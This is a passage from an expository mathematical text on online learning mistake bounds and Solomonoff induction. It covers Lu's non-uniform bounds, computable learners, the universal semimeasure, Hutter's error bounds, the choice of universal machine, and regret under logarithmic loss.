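They can differ when there are uncountably many inputs. Lu's example uses the first uncountable ordinal, an uncountable ordered collection that starts with all the whole numbers, followed by an element called ω, then ω + 1, and continues far beyond that. No sequence of its elements can decrease forever. The target is 1 at all inputs below some element α and 0 from α onward.

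The learner begins by predicting 1 everywhere. After a mistake at an input ξ, it predicts 0 from ξ onward and 1 below ξ. Each mistake happens at a smaller input than the one before, so there can be only finitely many. But the target alone doesn't determine a bound on their number. If the target is 0 everywhere, the opponent can present ω, then any whole number N, then N − 1 and so on down to 0, which causes N + 2 mistakes. The argument used for real thresholds shows that no other learner has a non-uniform bound either, because this class of thresholds is also uncountable.

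For arbitrary inputs, Lu's condition is about ranking evidence. Consider every finite set of labelled examples that fits at least one target. The class is consistent exactly when someone can put these sets in a single order such that

- two sets that contradict each other never have the same lowest-ranked subset, and
- for each target, no infinite sequence of sets that fit it keeps moving down the order.

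The learner predicts from the lowest-ranked subset of the examples it has seen. By the first condition, all sets with that lowest-ranked subset agree, so the learner can predict the labels they contain. If a prediction is wrong, the new example must move the data's lowest-ranked subset further down the order, which by the second condition can happen only finitely often. For functions with finitely many ones, the lowest-ranked subset can consist of all the examples labelled 1, which gives the direct method with five mistakes.

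The answer changes again if the opponent may switch targets, as long as some function in the class fits all the answers so far. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) shows that a learner can then keep its mistakes finite exactly when the class does not shatter a tree of infinite depth. A class can meet this condition even if it shatters trees of every finite depth. For example, thresholds at whole numbers have infinite dimension, but a learner can predict 0 until it sees a 1 at some input x. After that, only the finitely many thresholds up to x remain.

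| Class | One bound for all targets | A bound for each target | Finite count, fixed target | Finite count, changing target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most five ones on the real line | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Thresholds at whole numbers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Finitely many ones on the real line | no | yes | yes | no |
| Thresholds at rational points | no | yes | yes | no |
| Thresholds on the first uncountable ordinal | no | no | yes | yes |
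| Thresholds at real points | no | no | no | no |

### Random inputs

Drawing the inputs at random, instead of letting an opponent choose them, does not make more classes learnable with non-uniform bounds, at least when the learner does not know the probability distribution. Lu proves this when the bound for each target must hold with probability 1 under every distribution. Suppose an opponent can force more than m mistakes on some target with a finite sequence of inputs. If a distribution gives each of those inputs a positive probability, random draws may produce the same sequence, so the bound m fails with positive probability.

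A learner that knows the input distribution can ignore differences between functions if the inputs where they differ have total probability 0. Lu shows that a bound then exists exactly when there is a countable set of functions such that every target matches one of them up to such differences. For example, if the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a function that equals 1 at only finitely many inputs matches the function that is always 0, so a learner that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes on it, with probability 1. Real thresholds still have no such bound, because any two of them disagree on an interval of positive length.

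Mistakes on real thresholds still become rare. Suppose the learner predicts 1 only at or above the smallest input it has seen labelled 1. In round t it can be wrong only if the new input is the smallest of all the inputs labelled 1 so far. Each of the t inputs is equally likely to be that one, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes in the first million rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14.4.

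If the aim is only for the proportion of mistakes to tend to zero on random inputs, the relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class produces every combination of answers. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold gives 1 at one input and 0 at a larger one. Blanchard and Kpotufe contrast two extremes: finite VC dimension is enough when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, while finite Littlestone dimension is necessary against an unrestricted opponent. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth bounded the probability of a mistake in terms of the VC dimension and the number of examples. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that their bound is nearly the best possible.

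Knowing the inputs in advance also helps, even if an opponent chose them. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023) prove in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* that the number of mistakes over n rounds is then either n, proportional to log n, or below a constant. On n known inputs, real thresholds produce at most n + 1 different strings of answers, so the halving algorithm makes at most log₂(n + 1) mistakes, which is 19 for a million inputs.

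### Computable versions

The standard optimal algorithm compares the dimensions of sets of functions that may be infinite, which a program may be unable to do. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no program can decide for every class whether it has a uniform mistake bound, or whether a learner can keep its mistakes finite against a changing target.

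Every enumerated class of finite Littlestone dimension has a computable learner with a uniform mistake bound. This result dates from 2023 and 2024, and Kalociński and Steifer (2025) build on it in *Computable universal online learning*. Without an enumeration, such a learner may not exist even for a class of dimension 1. Delle Rose and colleagues cite such a class in which every function takes the value 1 on only finitely many inputs, yet no computable learner has a finite mistake bound.

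The effective Littlestone dimension is the smallest d for which some program, given any tree of depth d + 1, finds a path where no single function in the class gives all the answers. The ordinary dimension only requires that such a path exist.

A computable learner that always halts and makes at most d mistakes gives such a program. The program runs the learner down the tree and always takes the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction. The learner makes d + 1 mistakes on the resulting path, so no function in the class matches that path. The effective dimension of the class is therefore at most d.

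The reverse does not hold, because Delle Rose and colleagues construct a class of effective dimension 2 for which no computable learner has a uniform bound. While the learner's program runs on one input, they add rules that force the target to have the same value at more and more inputs. If the program halts with a prediction, they add a rule that gives all those inputs the opposite of the predicted value, and start again at the next free input. The learner therefore either fails to answer or is wrong every time.

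This obstacle disappears if the learner knows an upper bound N on the inputs it will see, because it then has only finitely many trees of depth d + 1 to check. The learner finds an impossible path in each tree and discards every string of answers that contains such a path. It can then run the standard optimal algorithm on the finitely many remaining strings, making at most d mistakes.

Lu's 2026 paper shows that, for non-uniform bounds and whole-number inputs, a computable learner that always halts can keep its mistakes finite on every target exactly when some enumerated class contains all the targets. After n rounds, the learner follows the first function with an index from 0 to n that fits the data. If the target has index k, the learner can make at most k mistakes before that index becomes available. After that, each mistake permanently rules out a smaller index, so the total is at most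 2k. A computable weighted vote reduces this to roughly log₂ k. Countability is not enough for a computable learner, since the class of all computable sequences is countable but no enumerated class contains it.

The enumeration is necessary. Suppose a learner makes finitely many mistakes on each target in a class. For each target, some finite set of data must lead the learner to predict correctly at every input, because otherwise an opponent could always find another input where it is wrong. A program can go through all finite data sets and list the prediction rule the learner uses after each one. This list is an enumerated class that contains every target.

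If the opponent may change the target as it answers, an enumeration of the class is no longer enough for a computable learner. Kalociński and Steifer construct an enumerated class on which some learner makes only finitely many mistakes but no computable learner does. They start from a tree of bit strings in which a program can check membership. The tree has only countably many infinite paths, at least one of which is uncomputable. The class contains each string in the tree, followed by infinitely many zeros. The opponent can follow the uncomputable path forever, because some member of the class always fits the answers so far. A computable learner that made only finitely many mistakes on that path would give us a program that computes it, and no such program exists. If the opponent must fix a target from the class in advance, it cannot use this path, and computable voting succeeds.

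## Solomonoff induction: a bound for every computable sequence

Computable voting needs a program that lists total functions, and no such list contains every computable sequence. Given any such list, take the sequence whose n-th bit is the opposite of the n-th bit of the n-th sequence listed. A program can compute this sequence from the list, but the sequence differs from every listed sequence in at least one bit, so it is not on the list.

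Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by voting over all programs, including those that stop printing. Listing all programs is easy because each is a finite string of bits. Sterkenburg explains that the opposite-bit argument then fails, because the n-th program may never print an n-th bit to reverse. The resulting predictor makes at most about k mistakes on any sequence with a k-bit description, but no program can compute its predictions exactly.

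### Programs and their weights

The programs run on a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its program from left to right, one bit at a time, and cannot erase a bit it has printed. It may print many bits between reads, and it may keep printing forever after it has read the whole program. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) specifies that the machine waits if it tries to read past the end of the program.

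A universal monotone machine can simulate any other monotone machine. Its input begins with a self-delimiting description of the machine to simulate, followed by that machine's own input.

As in voting by description length, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. For data x, the universal semimeasure M adds up the weights of the programs whose output begins with x:

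M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A program is minimal for x if no shorter beginning of it prints x. Without this condition, the sum would count a program again for every string of unread bits that could follow it. With the condition, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses supply the input, as Hutter notes in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. M(x) is therefore never more than 1.

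A small machine shows how the sum works. It is not universal, and it accepts only these programs:

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 0 0 0 … forever |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1 0 1 0 … forever |
| 110 | 1/8 | 1 0 1, then nothing more |
| 111 followed by any bits | 1/8 in total | those same bits |

Suppose the data are 1 0 1. Programs 10 and 110 both fit, with weights 1/4 and 1/8. The copying program also fits if its input continues with 101, which makes a six-bit program of weight 1/64. M(101) is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 = 25/64, or about 0.39.

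### Where probability goes missing

M(1010) and M(1011) add up to less than M(101), even though the next bit must be 0 or 1. M(1010) is 33/128 and M(1011) is 1/128, a total of 34/128, while M(101) is 50/128. The missing 16/128 is the weight of program 110, which printed 101 and then stopped.

A function P on finite strings of bits is a semimeasure if it is never negative, P is at most 1 for the empty string, and P(x) ≥ P(x0) + P(x1) for every string x. An ordinary probability measure satisfies the last two conditions with equality. M is a semimeasure but not a measure because some programs stop printing. A method that must work with listed programs cannot leave these programs out of the sum, because no general procedure can identify them.

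Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, compares it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can encode every prediction problem, they can also encode the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity.

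Because some probability is missing, there are two ways to turn M into a prediction. The first gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x). For the small machine after 1 0 1, this gives 0.66 to 0 and 0.02 to 1, with 0.32 left over. The second, normalisation, divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead, which gives about 0.97 and 0.03. Within each method, M(x0) and M(x1) are divided by the same number, so the two methods always agree on which bit is likelier.

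A program can approximate M(x) from below but cannot compute it exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a method that runs all programs in parallel and adds each program's weight to a total once that program has printed x. The total never decreases, and it approaches M(x).

### At most k mistakes, plus a constant

A learner that always predicts the more likely bit makes few mistakes on a computable target. The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the probability that M assigns to the data.

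The upper limit comes from the mistakes. Let x be the data so far, and suppose the learner predicts 0 but the true bit is 1. Then M(x1) ≤ M(x0), because the learner chose the likelier bit. Since the two add up to at most M(x), M(x1) is at most half of M(x). A correct prediction cannot raise M either, because M(xb) never exceeds M(x). M starts at 1 or less, so after m mistakes

M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 2^(−m).

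The lower limit comes from the target's own program. Suppose a program of ℓ bits prints the whole target. However long the data are, either this program or a beginning of it is among the minimal programs that print them, and its weight is at least 2^(−ℓ). Therefore

2^(−ℓ) ≤ M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 2^(−m),

and m ≤ ℓ. This is the argument for weighted voting again, with M(x) as the weight of the surviving hypotheses. The programs that stop printing do no harm, because their disappearance only lowers M, and the target's program is never among them.

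The description length k may be that of a slightly different kind of program, such as one that takes the number t of a round and returns the t-th bit. To print the sequence, the machine also needs an instruction to run that program for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This instruction takes c bits, where c is the same for every target, so ℓ ≤ k + c. The learner therefore makes at most k + c mistakes, written k + O(1), where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays below a fixed constant.

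The learner does not need to know the program or its length. Every program that prints the target gives a valid bound, and the shortest gives the best one. But no algorithm can find the best bound for every target, because none can always find the shortest program, as Leike points out in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

For some targets the bound is nearly exact. An opponent can again contradict the learner's first L predictions and then add only zeros, which forces at least L mistakes. Any string of L bits has a self-delimiting program of at most L + 2 log₂ L bits plus a constant (Hutter 2005, *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*). For L = 1,000, the learner makes at least 1,000 mistakes on a sequence whose description length is at most about 1,020 bits plus a constant.

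On other targets the learner makes far fewer than k mistakes. Many programs may print the target, and their combined weight can be much larger than that of the shortest one. The halving argument gives m ≤ log₂(1/M(x₁…xₙ)) for any data, computable or not, and the description length is only an upper bound on this quantity.

### Drawing the prediction at random

The learner can also guess 0 or 1 at random, with the probabilities that M gives, instead of always choosing the likelier bit. Let pₜ = M(x₁…xₜ)/M(x₁…xₜ₋₁) be the probability of the true bit in round t. M's probabilities for 0 and 1 may sum to less than 1, but even if all the missing probability counts as error, the probability of an error is at most 1 − pₜ. Normalisation can only raise the probability of the true bit, so the bound still holds.

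The proof uses the inequality 1 − p ≤ ln(1/p), which holds for every p from 0 to 1. At p = 0.9 the two sides are 0.1 and about 0.105, and at p = 0.5 they are 0.5 and about 0.693. Adding up the rounds gives

Σ(1 − pₜ) ≤ Σ ln(1/pₜ) = ln(1/(p₁p₂…pₙ)).

In the product p₁p₂…pₙ, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving M(x₁…xₙ) divided by M of the empty string. This ratio is at least 2^(−(k+c)). The sum of the error probabilities is therefore at most (k + c) ln 2, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) write as k ln 2 + O(1) in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. With k = 1,000, the learner makes on average at most about 693 errors plus a constant, where the average is over the learner's random guesses and the target is fixed.

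Random guessing has the lower bound but can still lead to more mistakes. Suppose M gives the true bit a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 rounds. A learner that predicts the likelier bit makes no mistakes, while one that guesses at random with M's probabilities makes ten on average. If the probability is 0.49 instead, the first learner makes 100 mistakes and the second about 51. The first learner's bound is higher because an opponent can choose bits whose probability is just below one half, and that learner gets every such bit wrong.

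Leike also gives a bound of about 1.4k for the learner that predicts the likelier bit. This follows from the random learner's bound of k ln 2. Each mistake happens in a round where the random learner would have erred with probability at least 1/2, so the learner makes at most 2k ln 2 mistakes. For k = 1,000 this gives 1,386, which is 386 more than the bound from the direct halving argument.

Solomonoff's 1978 bound on the squared errors in the predicted probabilities does not limit the number of mistakes the random learner makes. If the probability of a mistake in round t were 1/t, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mistakes would grow without limit. Hutter's *New Error Bounds* bounded the number of mistakes directly and concluded that Solomonoff prediction makes only finitely many on a computable sequence.

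### Why the sum includes every program

A simpler learner would find the shortest program that fits the data and predict whatever that program prints next. Hutter's 2005 paper shows how badly this can go. For any number s, Hutter builds a universal machine on which

- the program of s zeros prints zeros forever,
- s ones hand over the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine, and
- each of the other 2ˢ − 2 strings of s bits prints its own number of zeros, from none up to 2ˢ − 3, and then ones forever.

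The target is all zeros. In each of the first 2ˢ − 2 rounds, one s-bit program that still fits the data predicts a 1. The program for the target also has s bits, so the two are tied for shortest. If the learner breaks the ties the wrong way, it is wrong in all of these rounds, and each mistake rules out only one program.

M also includes the programs that predict 0. In round t they outnumber the single program that predicts 1 by 2ˢ − t − 1 to one, so M gives the wrong bit a probability of about 1/(2ˢ − t). For s = 64, these probabilities add up to about 44 over all the rounds, while the learner that follows the shortest program can make more than 18 quintillion mistakes. Any program for the ordinary machine runs on this one with just 64 extra bits in front, so this machine is not especially strange.

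### What computability contributes

A computable sequence has a program of finite length, and the weight of that program keeps the value M assigns to the sequence's prefixes from falling below a fixed positive number. The proof of the mistake bound uses no other property of the target. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the program's running time, even if the program takes a billion years to print each bit.

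Without such a program, the learner can be wrong in every round. Leike gives an example that goes back to Shane Legg. Let z be the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the learner predicts from the bits before it. M of the first n bits of z is at most 2^(−n). Guessing at random helps only a little, because the chance of an error is still at least 1/2 in every round.

This does not contradict the theorem, because z is incomputable. If some program of ℓ bits printed z, the learner would make at most ℓ mistakes on it. The same reasoning shows that no program computes the learner's predictions, since anyone who had such a program could use it to print z.

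A new predictor could handle this particular sequence by giving half of its weight to z and the other half to M. It would make at most one mistake on z, and the bound for every other target would rise by 1. But the new predictor would always be wrong on some other sequence. Weights that add up to at most 1 can be positive for only countably many sequences, and there are uncountably many sequences of bits. The computable sequences form a countable class that one machine can generate, and each has a finite description that fixes its weight.

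Part of a sequence can follow a simple rule even if the whole is incomputable. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A person would soon learn to predict the even bits. But if the odd bits are incomputable, so is the whole sequence, and the mistake bound does not apply. For some of these sequences, M(xb)/M(x) does not tend to 1 when b is the correct even bit.

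Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity explains the theorem, which is often taken as support for Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses. For each candidate, the proof needs M to give the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the candidate gives it. Other ways of weighting the candidates also have this property, called dominance. Any positive weight for the target is enough to make the number of mistakes finite. A preference for short programs does affect the size of the bound for each target, but which programs are short depends on the choice of machine.

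### Changing the universal machine

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can simulate V, some string q, d bits long, makes U treat the rest of its input as a program for V. If p prints a target on V, then q followed by p prints it on U. For every target, the shortest program on U is therefore at most d bits longer than the shortest on V. This result, called the invariance theorem, also holds with U and V exchanged, though the extra string may have a different length.

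In terms of probability, the theorem is that M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−d) M_V(x) for all data x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives both forms of the theorem, in which an additive constant in the program length becomes a multiplicative constant in the probability. With d = 64, the factor is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but it adds only 64 to the mistake bound.

U's ability to simulate every other machine matters here. Young points out that a machine may be able to print every string without having this ability. For example, a machine that copies its input to its output gives every string of n bits probability 2^(−n). A learner using this machine assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 in every round, even after a million zeros.

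Among machines that are universal in the full sense, some are still very bad for a given target. The following one is bad for the alternating sequence 1 0 1 0 …:

| Input begins with | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 0 0 0 … |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1 1 0 0 … |
| 001 | 1/8 | 1 0 0 0 … |
| 000 | 1/8 in total | whatever V prints for the rest of the input |

The machine is universal because it can run any program for V after three zeros. In round 1, the programs that predict 0 have a total weight of at least 1/2. Those that predict 1 have less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, because V does not print a 1 for every input. The learner therefore predicts 0 and is wrong. In round 2, the program 01 alone has weight 1/4 and predicts 1, while the programs that correctly predict 0 have less than 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the learner is wrong again. In round 3, the program 001 outweighs the programs that predict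 correctly, and the learner makes its third mistake in three rounds.

The same construction works for any number N of misleading programs, with V's programs starting after N zeros. If N is a million, the learner mispredicts the alternating sequence in each of the first million rounds. The theorem still holds, because the target's shortest program on this machine is more than a million bits long. Young makes the general point that a poor enough choice of universal machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

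A large bound does not always mean many mistakes. Suppose a machine prints nothing unless its input begins with N zeros. The target's shortest program is again N bits longer than on V, and the bound rises by N. But M is now 2^(−N) times its value on V for all non-empty data, so the likelier bit is the same in every round and the learner makes the same mistakes as on V. The extra mistakes on the other machine come from the programs that take up the weight V's programs have lost.

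### How much the choice matters

The usual reply is that the constant depends only on the machine, not on the target or the amount of data, so the constant divided by the number of rounds tends to zero as the rounds increase. Hutter, in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, adds that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), regard the choice of machine as a problem only for short data. They admit that for any short string, one can choose a machine that predicts any finite continuation. They propose putting prior knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all scientific knowledge, so that the learner always has a long string to work from.

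Sterkenburg replies that the difference between two machines' program lengths stays below a constant when the machines are fixed first and the data then grow. But someone who fixes the sequence first can choose machines that make the difference as large as they like. The machine with a million misleading programs is chosen this way, so no result about machines fixed in advance rules it out.

The same point limits Rathmanner and Hutter's remedy. Prior knowledge followed by data is still a finite string, so for any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. The remedy works if the machine is fixed before anyone assembles the string, but how much prior knowledge is enough then depends on the machine. Leike notes that a large constant prevents any finite-time guarantee that holds for all machines.

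On a computable target, the predictions of learners based on two different machines converge to each other, because each learner's error probabilities have a finite sum and so tend to zero. But Sterkenburg cites a proof that for any two such learners there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. The mistake bound implies that these sequences are incomputable.

With a finite amount of data, trusting one machine more than another needs a justification. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth contrasts a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the reverse holds. After a run of zeros, the natural machine makes another zero more probable, while the gruesome machine may make a one more probable. Neth argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine,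 the theory gives no reason to expect another zero.

Requiring that the machine and some standard machine V be able to simulate each other with short prefixes excludes the machine with a million misleading programs, which needs a million zeros before it can run a program for V. But the result depends on the choice of standard, because if the misleading machine were the standard, the requirement would exclude V. The requirement also does not help with targets whose programs are short compared with the prefixes. If two ordinary machines need 1,000-bit prefixes to simulate each other, a target with a 50-bit program on one may have a bound of 1,050 on the other.

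Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), call the choice of machine a big open question in algorithmic information theory. They also show that this choice can matter much more when a learner has to act. A predictor receives the correct bit after every round, so a bad machine adds only a limited number of extra errors. AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal mixture to choose actions for reward, observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its machine makes some action look dangerous, it may never try that action, so the bias can last forever.

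## Data with a random component

When a coin lands heads 70% of the time, no learner can keep its total number of errors finite. Even a predictor that knows the coin's bias can do no better than predict heads in every round, and it will be wrong in about 30% of them. That is about 3,000 errors after 10,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing. The error bound for computable sequences does not apply, because the coin produces an incomputable sequence with probability 1.

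Because some errors are unavoidable, theorists measure how far M's probabilities are from the true ones, how many more errors M makes than a predictor that knows the true probabilities, or how much greater M's loss is than a competitor's on whatever data arrive.

### How M covers random sources

A random source is a computable probability measure μ, which means that some program takes any finite string x and returns μ(x), the probability that the data begin with x. For the coin, a string with 7 heads and 3 tails has probability 0.7⁷ × 0.3³. The description length k is now the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ. A computable sequence is the special case in which μ gives probability 1 to every beginning of the sequence.

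M is a sum over deterministic programs, but a program can use the rest of its input as random bits. On the small machine in the last section, the copying program does this for a fair coin. For the 70% coin, a program can read its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and print heads if the number is below 0.7. It reads only as many digits as it needs to decide, then uses the digits after those for the next flip. In general, M(x) ≥ 2^(−(k+c)) μ(x) for every string x, where c is the same for all sources.

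### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Let yₜ be the true probability of a 1 in round t, given the earlier bits, and let zₜ be the probability that normalised M gives it. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 is

E[Σ (zₜ − yₜ)²] ≤ (k ln 2)/2 + O(1),

where E is the average over the sequences the source can produce. For k = 100 the right-hand side is about 35 plus a constant, however many rounds there are. Leaving out the constant, M's probability is therefore wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,466 rounds on average, since each such round adds at least 0.01 to the sum.

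The proof uses relative entropy, which for one round is

h = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the observed bit's probability under μ to its probability under M. As in the proof for random guesses, the intermediate terms cancel when the logarithms are added over many rounds, leaving the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x). M(x) is at least 2^(−(k+c)) μ(x), so the expected total H is at most (k + c) ln 2. Normalising M can only raise its value on x, so this limit still holds.

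The proof also uses the inequality 2(y − z)² ≤ h. For example, when y = 0.7 and z = 0.5, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is about 0.082. Summing over the rounds shows that twice the expected sum of squares is at most H, which gives the theorem.

Solomonoff notes in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that Peter Gács also proved the theorem for M without normalisation, but with a constant that can be much larger. Like the proof of the mistake bound, the proof requires only dominance. Hutter (2001) therefore extends the theorem, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, to any finite or countable list of sources with positive weights, and to any finite alphabet. If the true source has weight w, H is at most ln(1/w).

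### Errors beyond the unavoidable ones

Solomonoff's theorem already limits the extra errors for the 70% coin. M predicts tails only if it gives heads a probability of at most 0.5, which is at least 0.2 below the true value. Each such round adds at least 0.04 to the sum of squares, so for k = 100 the expected number of these rounds is at most about 866. Predicting tails instead of heads raises the chance of an error from 0.3 to 0.7, so the expected number of extra errors is at most about 347.

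This argument gets weaker as the coin gets closer to fair. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the limit is 6,931. If a source's probabilities keep approaching one half, the argument gives no fixed limit.

Hutter proved a bound that does not depend on how close the probabilities are to one half. Let E_μ be the expected number of errors in the first n rounds for an informed predictor, which knows μ and always predicts the likelier bit. Let E_M be the expected number for a learner that predicts the bit to which M gives the higher probability. Then

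0 ≤ E_M − E_μ < H + √(4E_μH + H²), with H < k ln 2 + O(1).

For the 70% coin with k = 100, H is about 69.3 if the constant is left out.

| Rounds | Errors of the informed predictor | Limit on M's extra errors | Limit on M's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 366 | 66.6% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 984 | 39.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 9,190 | 30.9% |

After 1,000 rounds the bound is useless, since guessing by tossing a fair coin gives an error rate of 50%. After a million rounds the bound is within one percentage point of the best possible rate. It is still much weaker than the limit of 347 for this particular coin, because it has to hold for every source with the same description length.

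To prove the bound, Hutter shows that in every round the learner's chance of an error is at most (A + 1) times the informed predictor's chance plus (B + 1) times the relative entropy h. This holds for any A > 0 if B = A/4 + 1/A. Summing over the rounds gives at most

H + A(E_μ + H/4) + H/A

extra errors. The best choice, A = √(H/(E_μ + H/4)), turns the last two terms into the square root in the bound.

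The bound depends on the number of rounds only through E_μ and H, and H never exceeds a fixed limit. So if the informed predictor makes finitely many errors on average, M does too. Suppose a source tosses a fair coin ten times and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The informed predictor makes five errors on average. If k = 100, M makes at most 148 more, again ignoring the constant. On a computable sequence, E_μ is 0 and the bound becomes 2H, which is the limit of about 1.4k from the last section.

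A smaller set of candidates gives a smaller upper bound on the extra errors. Suppose a learner knows that the data come from a coin whose chance of heads is a whole percentage from 1 to 99, and gives each of the 99 possibilities the same weight. Then H is at most ln 99, or about 4.6, and the learner makes fewer than 240 extra errors in 10,000 tosses of the 70% coin. Unlike M, this mixture is easy to compute.

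No predictor has fewer expected errors than the informed one, so Hutter's bound also limits how many more errors M makes in expectation than any other predictor, including an uncomputable one.

Always predicting the likelier bit matters here. A predictor that uses the 70% coin's true probability but guesses at random, saying heads 70% of the time, is wrong in 42% of rounds. In a betting game described by Hutter, a dealer has one die with four black faces and two white ones, and another with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. A bet costs $3 and returns $5 if the player names the right colour. A player who knows the rule and names the likelier colour gains 33 cents per round on average, while one who knows the rule but guesses at random with the true probabilities loses 22 cents. A learner that names the colour to which M assigns the higher probability can expect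 an overall profit after at most about 229 × k rounds, plus a constant. For k = 100, that is nearly 23,000 rounds plus the constant.

### Logarithmic loss on arbitrary data

These bounds assume that a computable source produces the data. Regret bounds compare the learner with a competitor on the same data, and some hold for every sequence.

Logarithmic loss is one way to score probabilities. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that occurred, its loss in that round is −log₂ p. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.7 loses about 0.51 when heads comes up and 1.74 when tails does. Because logarithms turn products into sums, a predictor's total loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability it gives to all of x.

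A mixture that includes a competitor with weight w assigns every string at least w times the probability the competitor assigns it. Sterkenburg derives from this that the mixture's regret relative to the competitor is at most −log₂ w on every sequence. For M and a competitor with description length k, the bound is k + O(1).

Suppose 10,000 tosses contain 7,000 heads. The competitor that always assigns heads probability 0.7 has a total loss of about 8,813, so with k = 100, M's total loss is at most 8,913 plus a constant. This bound holds even if somebody chose the order of the heads and tails to mislead the learner.

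Sterkenburg distinguishes this guarantee from reliability, which requires the predictions to converge to the truth if the source is computable. The assumption that nature is computable is hard to evaluate. A regret bound requires only the competing predictors to be computable, and any prediction method people can develop is plausibly computable.

Logarithmic loss is a poor way to compare a learner with a competitor that makes definite predictions. The rule "always heads" gives tails a probability of 0, so its loss becomes infinite at the first tail. From then on the regret bound no longer limits M's loss, even though the rule is right in 70% of rounds.

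### Counting errors when no hypothesis fits

One can compare a learner with such rules by counting errors directly. In the agnostic setting, which Lu also studies, an opponent chooses any sequence of inputs and answers in advance, and no hypothesis in the class has to fit it. The regret against a hypothesis after T rounds is the learner's expected number of errors minus the number the hypothesis makes.

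This regret has no constant bound, even with only two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". An opponent who contradicts every prediction of a deterministic learner forces T errors in T rounds, while one of the two hypotheses makes at most T/2.

A learner that randomizes its guesses can do better, but it cannot avoid regret of order √T. If a fair coin decides the answers, every learner makes T/2 errors on average. The better of the two hypotheses averages about T/2 − 0.4√T errors, because the numbers of zeros and ones are rarely equal. For T = 10,000, this is about 4,960 errors, compared with the learner's 5,000, so some fixed sequence of answers must cause the learner a regret of at least about 40.

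For classes of Littlestone dimension d, Lu cites a lower bound on regret proportional to √(dT). Weighted voting comes close to this bound if each error only slightly reduces a hypothesis's weight and the learner chooses its prediction at random according to the weights. When a class is a countable union of parts with finite dimension, Lu gives a learner whose regret against a hypothesis in a part of dimension d grows like √(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The same condition on the class allows a finite error count when some hypothesis fits the data. For all other classes, the regret per round may shrink arbitrarily slowly.

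### From averages to single sequences

Solomonoff's and Hutter's bounds are averages over everything the source might produce, so they allow a few sequences on which M does much worse. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, show how rare these must be. They measure how far M's probabilities are from the true ones by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. For example, the distance between a 50% and a 70% chance of heads is about 0.042.

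For k = 100, again leaving out the constant, the expected number of rounds in which M is at least this far from the truth is at most about 1,643. The probability of 2,117 or more such rounds is at most about 1 in 22,000.

Solomonoff's theorem also implies that M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, because a sum with a finite average is finite with probability 1. Exceptions are still possible. For example, a fair coin could land tails forever, and M's probability of tails would then approach 100% instead of staying near 50%. This exception is harmless because an endless run of tails doesn't look random. One might hope that M converges on every sequence that does.

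A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if the ratio M(x)/μ(x) stays below some fixed number for every beginning x of the sequence. Such a sequence passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, and the source produces one with probability 1. A large ratio means that x has a pattern that μ does not account for. For a run of n tails from a fair coin, μ(x) is 2^(−n) while M(x) stays above a fixed positive number, so the ratio grows without limit.

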